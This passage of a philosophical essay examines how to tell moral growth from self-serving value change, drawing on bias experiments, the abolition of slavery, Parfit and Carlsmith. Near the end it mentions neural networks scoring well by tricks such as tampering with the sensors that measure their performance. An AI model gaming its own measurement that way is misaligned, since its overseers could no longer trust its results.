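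The people who denied that race had influenced them may have been right. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 55 people in 100 would accept sacrificing Chip and 40 would accept sacrificing Tyrone. The name might then make a difference to only 15 of them, and the other 85 could truthfully deny its influence. An experiment on a group shows that someone was influenced, but not who. The 15 would presumably deny it just as sincerely, so a sincere denial is only weak evidence that a motive had no influence.

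In another of these experiments, 38 students responded to both trolley stories in turn. Their two answers were nearly identical, with a correlation of 0.98. Liberals who first rejected sacrificing Tyrone also rejected sacrificing Chip, while those who considered Chip first accepted both sacrifices. All the students said that race should play no part. A friend checking one of these liberals for bias would have found that she applied her principle even-handedly, although which principle she applied depended on whose name came first.

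The samples were small, and several of the results were barely statistically significant. The experiment with both stories gives especially weak evidence about the effect of order, because its analysis seems to treat each student's two nearly identical answers as coming from different people. In a final experiment, unscrambling sentences about patriotism or diversity shifted people's views on civilian deaths, but this kind of subtle prompting has replicated poorly. The general idea has better support. Voelkel and Brandt (2018), in *The Effect of Ideological Identification on the Endorsement of Moral Values*, ran two preregistered experiments with 958 people and found that the moral values liberals and conservatives endorse depend partly on which group is in question. This is consistent with the trolley result, though it doesn't replicate it.

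### Advisers who hear about their commission too early

People who give self-serving advice may have deceived themselves, or they may be lying. *Bribing the Self* (Gneezy, Saccardo and colleagues, 2020) reports an experiment that separates the two. Participants recommended one of two investments to a client and earned a commission that depended on which one they recommended. Some learned about the commission before they looked at the investments. Others learned about it after they had judged the investments privately, but before they gave their advice.

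Advisers in both groups knew about the money by the time they advised the client, so any who were willing to lie for it could do so. But those who had known about it from the start gave more biased advice, and their private opinions of the investments had shifted too. Some of the bias must therefore have arisen earlier, while they believed they were working out which investment was better. According to Institutional Investor's *Advisor Ethics Can Resemble a House of Mirrors*, the experiments recruited more than 2,000 people through Amazon's Mechanical Turk.

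If an adviser concludes that A is better, then learns of a commission on B and recommends B, she knows she is doing so for the commission, much as someone who deliberately installs a value in herself knows why she is doing it. If she hears about the commission before she compares the two, she can recommend B with a clear conscience, as in motivated value change.

Gneezy and colleagues also varied the strength of the justification for choosing the option that paid more. The bias persisted when the justification was weak and disappeared when there was none. This is mildly encouraging about people's honesty, but less encouraging about moral questions, where there is nearly always some justification for the convenient answer.

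Saccardo suggests in a Carnegie Mellon University press release that firms could delay telling advisers about their commissions. Doing the same for values would be hard, because someone who wonders whether she ought to care about wild animals, or about her employer, generally already knows what she would gain or lose by caring.

In later experiments, published in 2023, Saccardo and Marta Serra-Garcia let advisers choose whether to see their incentive before or after the information about quality. About 30 per cent chose to see the quality information first, which limited their opportunity for self-deception, while more than 40 per cent preferred to see the incentive first. Some of the larger group may just have been curious about what they would be paid, but the smaller group apparently expected that seeing the incentive first would bias their judgement. People may be unable to notice a bias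 while it is affecting them, yet still know that they are prone to it and act in advance to limit it.

### Whether expertise helps

Eric Schwitzgebel and Fiery Cushman tested professional philosophers, who spend years learning to notice when a consideration is irrelevant, on trolley problems and similar puzzles. They reported in 2012 that the order of the cases affected the philosophers' verdicts about as much as it affected other people's. Order also influenced which general moral principles the philosophers endorsed afterwards, much as the name that came first seems to have done for the liberal students.

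In a further 2015 study, Schwitzgebel and Cushman made some participants wait and encouraged them to think about other ways of describing the case. This didn't reduce the effects of order or wording. The effects were also no smaller among philosophers who said they already had a stable opinion on the question, or that it was their area of expertise.

These experiments show that training in ethics doesn't reliably stop an irrelevant factor from changing a verdict, even on a case the person has taught for years. They don't show that rewards bias philosophers, because nobody gains anything from reading the footbridge case before the switch case. But a factor that also brought money or esteem would probably be at least as hard to resist. An expert who wanted to reach a particular conclusion would presumably have more arguments for it than a beginner would, though these studies didn't test that.

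These results also do not show that philosophers are no better than others at ethics in general. A philosopher's expertise may lie mostly in working on a problem for ten years among colleagues who look for mistakes, which is different from giving a quick verdict on a stock example. But the results are a reason not to accept her assurance that she, at least, changed her mind because of the arguments.

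### Applying the incentive test to one person

The incentive test needs careful wording before anyone can apply it to one person. Jane first listened to music to get a good grade in a class. Without the grade, she wouldn't have taken the class that led her to love music. Her change depended on the reward, so she fails a crude version of the test, even though she is a clear case of learning.

The grade got Jane to pay attention without determining what she would find. A better version of the test keeps attention fixed and varies which verdict is rewarded. In Jane's case, we consider whether she would still have loved the music if she had listened just as carefully but the good grades had gone to students who found it tedious. She probably would have, at least if the rest of her story is true. Tom, whose group trained him to love worthless poems, would have learned to despise the same poems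 if his friends had despised them. The experiment on advisers had roughly this form, because everyone examined the same investments and the researchers varied only whether people knew about the money while examining them.

The test also concerns what would have happened if the rewards had been absent from the beginning. Taking them away now is less informative, because an attitude can outlive the incentive that produced it. Tom would give up the free suppers before he gave up the poems, and the students who read both trolley stories kept to their first answer when the names changed.

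It is usually better to look for other people who saw the same things and stood to gain from the opposite conclusion than to run the test in one's head. The researchers asked for almost the same mental test when they asked people who had read about the lifeboat whether another race would have changed their answers, and nearly everyone said no. The recruit's colleague could ask an engineer who left for a competitor what she thinks of the firm's products. If she admires them too, that is stronger evidence than ten more years of his own admiration. Such comparisons are rougher than an experiment, since people who leave a firm differ in other ways from those who stay.

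The test gives a probability and not a verdict, as an example with purely illustrative numbers shows. Someone has changed one of her values. Before you know what was in it for her, you think it equally likely that she was learning or that a motive was at work. If she was learning, the chance that she would end up making this change was 0.6, whether it paid or not, because learning takes no notice of the pay. If a motive was at work, the chance was 0.8 if the change was rewarded and only 0.1 if it was costly. Then

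P(learning | rewarded change) = (0.5 × 0.6) / (0.5 × 0.6 + 0.5 × 0.8) = 0.30 / 0.70 ≈ 43%

P(learning | costly change) = (0.5 × 0.6) / (0.5 × 0.6 + 0.5 × 0.1) = 0.30 / 0.35 ≈ 86%.

Hearing that the change was rewarded lowers your confidence by only seven points, whereas hearing that it left the person worse off raises it by 36. This is because learning and motives both often produce rewarded changes, but motives seldom produce changes that leave people worse off. With these numbers, it would be a mistake to dismiss a person's new value just because it has benefited her.

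A reward can be a good reason to re-examine a new value, but the value may still hold up. In version A, the community saved a great deal of money when it stopped caring about wild animals, but it had also discovered that the animals felt nothing. Sometimes the reward depends on the value's merit. Surgeons earn respect partly because surgery saves lives, so respect and a sound reason for valuing surgery tend to occur together. The 43 per cent is the probability that she *learned* the value, not that the value is good. The probability that it is good would be higher if motives sometimes lead people to good values by accident.

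A change of values that brings losses is weaker evidence of learning than the 86 per cent figure implies, because losses are often easier to see than rewards. A student who becomes a radical may lose her parents' approval and gain that of everyone she now lives with. Her parents will think she has sacrificed a lot for her convictions. If the hidden approval raised the probability that a motive would have produced the change from 0.1 to 0.5, the probability of learning would fall from 86 to about 55 per cent.

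Some evidence suggests that positions which look risky can bring rewards of this sort. Rost, Stahel and Frey (2016), in *Digital Social Norm Enforcement*, analysed 532,197 comments posted on 1,612 online petitions over three years. During waves of public outrage, commenters who gave their names were more aggressive than anonymous ones, although one would expect anonymity to make people nastier. Signing an angry comment exposes the writer to retaliation, but it also shows her allies which side she is on. *Prestige, Pride, and Belief*, a 2026 theoretical review, similarly describes online outrage as partly status signalling, since moralised posts attract more attention than others. Status signalling would explain the result, although Rost and colleagues didn't measure whether the named commenters gained any status.

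Making a sacrifice might also motivate someone to change her values. If dissonance theory is right, someone who has given up a great deal for a cause has a strong incentive to believe the sacrifice was worthwhile, and may come to value the cause *because* of what she gave up. The failed replication makes this less certain than it seemed twenty years ago, but it tested only one method, and people do find it hard to admit that a sacrifice was pointless. To apply the test to the radical student, we would need to know whose approval she wanted when her views began to change, and how much she had given up before she was convinced.

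## Whether the distinction can separate growth from corruption in a long reflection

A society would need some way to tell during a long reflection whether its values were improving. It could not reliably do this by counting a change of values as growth if people made it for right-kind reasons and as corruption if they made it for wrong-kind ones. This test works for version A, where a discovery about the wild animals ended the community's concern, and for version B, where a treatment ended it. It has trouble with version C, where the bias worked through arguments that were all about the animals, but it would fail even if nobody reasoned in this biased way.

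### Sincere arguments with bad conclusions

In another invented case, machines look after the wild animals without burdening anyone, and the members of the community love having them around. A philosopher then argues that only beings with interests matter morally, and that a being has an interest in something only if it cares about that thing. The philosopher concludes that because wild mice don't care about next winter, it doesn't matter what happens to them then. The members hate this conclusion. They spend years looking for a mistake, fail to find one, and reluctantly switch off the machines.

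The argument confuses what someone takes an interest in with what is in their interest. A vaccination is in a baby's interest even though the baby knows nothing about it, and mice can fare badly next winter without ever thinking about it. The mice starved even though the members had only right-kind reasons for what they did and none of them gained by it.

Calling these people corrupt would be unfair, and a defender of the proposal could say they made an honest mistake. But a long reflection is supposed to keep honest mistakes from becoming permanent. The defender could also require *good* reasons of the right kind, which would exclude the argument about mice. That is a better account of growth, but it wouldn't have helped the members, who already thought their reasons were good.

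Wei Dai (2026), in *The Long (Self-)Correction*, expects errors like this. Dai thinks humans are bad at philosophy, don't realise how bad they are, and are easily misled by plausible arguments, such as those for Ayn Rand's Objectivism or dialectical materialism. Dai prefers the term "long self-correction" because "long reflection" suggests that people have only lacked time to think.

Toby Ord replied to Dai that he saw the two ideas as parts of the same thing. But he was more hopeful, because moral ideas have improved so much over three thousand years, even though few people were free to think about them for most of that time. He expects the traps in a long reflection to work slowly enough for people to learn about them and avoid them. Slowness may not be enough, as it wasn't in version C. The past three thousand years also contained many separate societies, so one could reject what another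 had come to believe. If all of humanity reflected together and made the same mistake, no outsiders could point it out.

### Mixed motives in the abolition of slavery

Reasons of the wrong kind can also help to bring about a good change. The British campaign against slavery is a well-documented example. According to HistPhil (2023), antislavery pamphlets, poems and sermons filled the country within a few years of the movement's start, local groups petitioned Parliament, and people of different classes and religions boycotted slave-grown sugar. Parliament abolished the slave trade in 1807 and slavery in 1833.

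The University of Bath's *Movements must be built from the bottom up* describes John Newton, a deeply religious man who worked in the slave trade without moral scruples. He came to view it with horror only later in life, after abolitionists had begun to challenge it seriously. He hadn't lacked the relevant facts, because he had seen for himself how slaves suffered.

In *Moral Capital*, the historian Christopher Leslie Brown (2006) attributes the timing of organised opposition to slavery, among people who already disliked it, to the American Revolution. The quarrel over the colonists' rights made slavery a political issue, and defeat left many people in Britain anxious about their nation and its empire. On his account, opposing slavery had once seemed eccentric but became a way to show one's virtue. Asterisk's interview with him, *Making Sense of Moral Change*, also traces the movement to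 the political and moral climate after the war. Brown also thinks that abolition could easily not have happened. 80,000 Hours, in its podcast summary of his view, notes that many civilisations had slavery and some of their members questioned it, but that no lasting and successful campaign against it began anywhere else.

If Brown is right, the wish for a good reputation helped cause abolition. That wish is a reason to be *seen* opposing slavery, and perhaps to become someone who sincerely opposes it, but it has no bearing on whether slavery is wrong. Economic interests may have played a similar part. The Berkley Center's *Adam Rothman’s Visit to the Moral Innovation Seminar* describes a dispute about this between the historians David Brion Davis and Thomas Haskell. Haskell took Davis to be saying that class interest had led powerful people to deceive themselves, which would make abolition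 partly a case of motivated value change. He replied that class interest couldn't explain the movement, and argued that life in a market economy had given people new ways to imagine and respond to suffering that had been obvious all along. If so, the market directed people's attention, much as Jane's wish for a good grade directed hers.

The philosopher Kwame Anthony Appiah has argued that a sense of honour often helped end practices such as slavery, duelling and foot-binding. Hanno Sauer, in *Moral Teleology* (2023), doubts anyone can show that honour had this effect, and suspects that the elites involved were mostly defending class distinctions. But he thinks abolition would count as moral progress even if some of its causes were unattractive, and he advises people who want a better world to put up with "imperfect allies".

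That seems right about progress. A man who signed an antislavery petition to impress his neighbours helped to end a terrible practice, whether or not he had learned anything. If his neighbours had admired slave traders, as people in many places once did, the same wish would have led him to oppose abolition. So his motive doesn't count against abolition, but any conviction he later acquired is weak evidence for it. Newton's conviction is harder to assess. The movement gave him arguments that may have made him reconsider what he had seen, but it also changed what respectable people thought of his past.

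Philosophers disagree about whether improvements of this kind should count as *moral* progress. Allen Buchanan and Rachell Powell require people to have exercised or improved their moral capacities, while Sauer requires only a morally desirable change. In his example, laboratory-grown meat could end factory farming even if companies develop it mainly for profit and customers buy it for the taste. He expects people to become less tolerant of cruelty to animals once they no longer depend on it, and notes that interest in poverty, measured by how often writers used the word, grew as poverty declined. If he is right, how much people care depends partly on how much they must give up. Concern disappeared under a heavy burden in version C, and cheap substitutes for meat might increase concern for animals by making it less demanding.

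### Uneven scrutiny

The effect of convenience on a whole community can be large even when it enters no one's reasoning. Suppose, purely as an illustration, that a community considers 100 changes to its values that would make life easier and 100 that would make it harder. Half of each group are sound. The members check each proposed change by looking for mistakes in the case for it. A sound change always passes, and each check has an even chance of catching an unsound one. But the members are busy, and they check convenient changes once and costly ones three times. The expected results are:

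Convenient changes accepted: 50 + 50 × 1/2 = 75, of which 50/75 ≈ 67% are sound

Costly changes accepted: 50 + 50 × (1/2)³ ≈ 56, of which 50/56 ≈ 89% are sound.

The community's values drift towards convenience, though nobody accepts a change because it is convenient. About 31 of the changes it accepts are unsound, and 25 of those are convenient. The members could give a right-kind reason for each of them. A critic who reviewed the accepted changes one at a time might find some bad arguments, but she would see the bias only if she also counted how many checks each argument had received.

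The members could do better with the same 400 checks if they checked each of the 200 changes twice. About 62 changes of each sort would pass, 80 per cent of them sound, and the community would accept only 25 unsound changes in total. A second check on a convenient change catches more mistakes, on average, than a third check on a costly one, because fewer mistakes remain by the third check.

The example assumes, generously, that sound changes always pass. If each check also wrongly rejected a sound change one time in ten, the uneven policy would reject about 14 of the 50 sound but demanding changes and only 5 of the 50 sound and convenient ones. Those 14 could include some of the most important changes, since ending an injustice usually requires somebody to give up a good deal. Members of such a community might still be proud of how carefully they examine demanding moral claims.

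### Theories that recommend disbelief in themselves

In *Reasons and Persons*, Parfit (1984) gave a similar bias as one reason moral theories can have bad effects on the people who believe them. Consequentialists hold that everyone ought to do whatever makes the outcome best. But someone who wants a person dead will find it easy to believe that the death would be for the best, so a consequentialist has reason to want people strongly disposed not to kill. Parfit also considered the possibility that outcomes would be better if people stopped believing consequentialism and accepted an improved form of ordinary morality, on which stealing, for example, is wrong in itself. Consequentialism would then be self-effacing.

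This advice rests on a state-given reason, because it appeals to the effects of believing consequentialism, which have no bearing on whether consequentialism is true. Parfit illustrates this with a story in which Satan causes belief in the best moral theory to have bad effects by that theory's own standard. If the best theory forbids deceit, for example, everyone who believes it becomes more deceitful. People would do better to believe a different theory, but the best theory would still be the best.

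The new belief may also be false. In another of Parfit's stories, he is stranded on an island with someone who has a bomb and has enslaved him by threatening to blow them both up. Each can tell how the other is disposed to act. Parfit could free himself by becoming someone who ignores all threats, but only if he came to believe that ignoring threats is always rational. That belief is worth acquiring, so he acquires it. Then his former master, forgetting the change, threatens to explode the bomb unless Parfit hands over a coconut. Parfit refuses, and they both die. His refusal was irrational even though it was rational to acquire the belief that led to it.

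A reviewer in The New York Review of Books accepted that a theory can frustrate its own aims in such ways without being mistaken, but said that this causes "initial uneasiness". Some philosophers see a more serious problem. If people construct morality together, perhaps an acceptable theory must be one that everyone could publicly acknowledge, as John Rawls held, and a self-effacing theory would fail this test. Parfit left the question open, partly because he doubted that consequentialism was wholly self-effacing.

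During a long reflection, a society might follow such advice and later misread what it had done. Its historians would find that nearly everyone had once been a consequentialist and had later stopped, and they might well infer that somebody had refuted the theory. Parfit thought that people would have to hide the real reason for the change, even from themselves, because they couldn't sincerely hold the new beliefs while remembering why they had acquired them. He imagined hypnosis for the present generation, a different upbringing for the next, and concealment from future historians. He also saw that if the new morality later increased the risk of a nuclear war, nobody would think of revising it, since nobody would remember that people had adopted it for its good effects.

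His precaution was that a few people should go on believing consequentialism, keep convincing evidence of the self-deception, and act only if the new morality became disastrous. Reflectors who followed him would want to preserve the old theory, the best case for it, and a plain statement that they gave it up because of the effects of believing it. They should also record the benefits they expected and the conditions under which the advice would no longer apply, so that someone could check. They should record the method too, because if hypnosis produced the new belief, the number of people who hold it is no evidence that it is true.

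It is difficult to decide who should have access to this record. The new beliefs may not survive if everyone can read it, but if only a few can, those few have power over everyone else's morality, an arrangement Bernard Williams compared to colonial government. Values that people can keep while knowing what they are for don't raise this problem, and Queloz thinks truthfulness is one of them. Secrecy is also especially harmful to a society whose main business is finding out what is valuable, because all its later arguments would start from a false account of why people gave up earlier views. That seems reason enough to prefer a less useful belief that would survive if everyone could read the record.

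An open record can also be inaccurate. The minutes in version C would show that the case for concern had lost a long debate. They would mislead anyone who trusted them, unless the members had also noted how long they spent on each argument and what they stood to gain if it failed.

### Whether better-informed people could decide

One possible test of whether a change was growth is to ask what people would value if they knew all the facts and had thought everything through. Some philosophers hold that a thing is valuable for a person *because* she would value it under those conditions. Carlsmith (2021), in *On the limits of idealized values*, is drawn to this view but doubts that it yields one authoritative answer.

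Carlsmith imagines a version of himself with a brain the size of a galaxy. This being wants to fill the world with intricate patterns of light bouncing between tiny machines, and can explain their appeal only by a vague comparison with abstract jazz. The present Carlsmith would rather have happy puppies, but the being tells him that choosing them would be a terrible mistake. It may see something precious that he can't, or it may have gone wrong. Someone who thinks value is independent of people's attitudes can say there is a fact about which of these is true. But on the view Carlsmith is examining, the idealised self is supposed to be the standard, so nothing further can show that it has gone wrong.

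A person may also have many idealized selves, since two versions of them who learn the same facts in different orders might end up with different values. Carlsmith could pick the method of reflection he favours now, but he is unsure which one that is and might be mistaken about it. He could instead pick the method he would favour after using it, but brainwashing can pass that test because it can make people approve of having been brainwashed.

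Carlsmith also considers testing whether the same persuasion would have worked regardless of its content, which is close to the definition of an installed value. He finds this test too narrow, because a novel might turn altruists into egoists through its content, without any false statements or errors of logic. Readers would disagree about whether that was brainwashing or insight. The test is also too broad, since most people would have loved whatever town they grew up in. Love of one's home town is usually an installed value on the definitions used here, but it is hardly corrupt.

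Reflection can still be useful despite these difficulties. Carlsmith expects his possible idealised selves to agree on a good deal. For example, none of the plausible ones would devote their lives to eating bricks. Reflection may therefore rule out many values without choosing between the rest. He suggests treating idealised selves as advisers whom a person can choose whether to trust, and he thinks that forming values is partly creation rather than discovery.

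A related worry is that any verdict of "growth" relies on values the judge already holds. This applies even to version A, where most people would call the change an improvement because they think the animals' feelings were what mattered. But a member who valued wild creatures as living things might see only a loss, and the discovery that they feel nothing wouldn't address her objection.

Sauer replies to a similar objection about moral progress. He grants that we judge the past by present standards, but says that we do the same in science, and that present standards didn't replace earlier ones at random. They developed from the earlier ones as people found fault with the old rules on those rules' own terms. He compares this to a society of chess players who gradually adopt rules from poker because some of them are unhappy with chess, rather than waking up one day as poker players.

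This answers the charge that our standards are arbitrary, but it doesn't separate growth from corruption, because the indifference in version C also grew out of earlier values, step by step. Still, some verdicts rely on far fewer assumptions than others. People who disagree about whether wild animals matter can still agree that the price of feeding them is no evidence about whether they suffer. They can therefore agree that the debate in version C went wrong without first deciding what it should have concluded.

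### Safeguards

Giving convenient and costly changes the same number of checks may not be enough to stop the drift in the numerical example. If all the reviewers pay for the animals' food, they may overlook the same mistakes, in which case three checks would catch few more than one. People probably also think of more arguments for conclusions that suit them. Suppose the community considered 200 convenient changes and still only 50 were sound. With two checks each, about 37 unsound ones would pass, and only 57 per cent of the accepted changes would be sound. Convenient changes would then need more scrutiny than costly ones.

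A society could also ask people to judge arguments before they know who gains. This kind of delay made the advisers in Gneezy and colleagues' experiment less biased. Members of a reflecting community usually know what they give up by caring, but they could agree on what would count as evidence of suffering before anyone studied a particular species. People who had to choose a principle before they knew whom it would affect might also stick to it afterwards, as the students who read about Tyrone and Chip did. The risk of hiding details is that some of them may be morally relevant.

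Those whom a change would harm are often best placed to see what is wrong with it. Elizabeth Anderson (2014), in *The Quest for Free Labor*, argues that societies are more likely to correct systematic moral biases when everyone affected can help design and interpret experiments in new ways of living. Her example is the search for a system of free labour after slavery in Haiti, Jamaica and the United States. By fighting over the terms of their work, freed people shaped what others understood by freedom. Wild animals can't take part in this way. The community could appoint people to speak for them, but these advocates would not go hungry if they lost, and their salaries might depend on the members who wanted to save money.

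A library is not enough to preserve discarded views. After the treatment in version B, a member could read an eloquent plea for the animals and understand every sentence without being moved. The community would do better to leave some members untreated, so that someone could still say what the others had lost. These people would need enough money and standing to be taken seriously.

Ord puts most weight on avoiding irreversible steps, and the prospect of better evidence is often a good reason to postpone a verdict. But a change of values can be hard to undo even when the means to undo it exist. Even if every pharmacy stocked an antidote, the members of version B might never want it, because the treatment removed their main reason for taking it. A treatment that wore off after ten years would be safer, because the members would care again when they had to decide whether to repeat it, and would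 face whatever had happened to the animals in the meantime. The deaths of the animals that had starved would still be irreversible.

A reader of Dai's essay suggested using present values as an alarm. If nearly everyone came to hold values that people in 2026 would hate, that might be a sign that some all-consuming ideology had taken over. The reader also saw that earlier societies with the same rule might have kept wives obedient to their husbands forever. The rule is more reasonable if the alarm only starts an inquiry and can't block the change.

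A more ambitious proposal is to have AI screen arguments before people hear them, because some ideas might convert people who merely consider them, whether or not the ideas are any good. A powerful AI could simulate someone hearing an argument and examine what happened in the simulated mind. It would pass the argument if the person was persuaded by following the reasoning, and flag it if the argument had exploited some quirk of the brain. The idea comes from research on neural networks, where engineers want to know whether a system got a high score by doing its job or by some trick, such as tampering with the sensors that measure its performance.

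However, the screener needs a standard for good persuasion, and it is unclear where that would come from. Engineers could train it to flag anything unusual, but unusual persuasion can be good. In version C, people normally formed opinions by going easy on convenient arguments. A screener trained on those people would let this through, and might flag the rare member who changed her mind because she had watched an animal starve. Engineers could instead train it on subjects where everyone agrees on what good reasoning is, such as arithmetic, but people would still dispute whether the same standards apply to values.

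Kanwal and Tran (2026) face a similar difficulty in *Constructive Alignment*. They argue that AI systems already help shape what people want, so developers should govern this influence as well as try to satisfy existing preferences. They want people's values to develop in ways that are coherent, that people endorse on reflection, that have a basis in knowledge, and that limit manipulation. The members of version C have coherent values and endorse them. A critic would dispute whether those values have a basis in knowledge, but she would need her own standard to do so.

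A more modest screener could avoid part of the problem by running the incentive test, which would present the same argument to simulated people who stood to gain from opposite conclusions and report whether they still agreed. The test assumes that the gains are irrelevant, but it doesn't require a view about whether wild animals matter. It would detect the bias in version C but miss the argument about mice, which fooled people who had nothing to gain.

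Such a system might also come too late or give someone too much power. Ord and Dai both intend their proposals to come before superintelligent AI, so a society that followed them would have only narrower tools. Dai also wants to prevent anyone from permanently derailing the process, but whoever controlled the screener could derail it by keeping unwelcome arguments from everyone else. If the screener could only attach warnings, people could still hear the arguments and judge the warnings for themselves.
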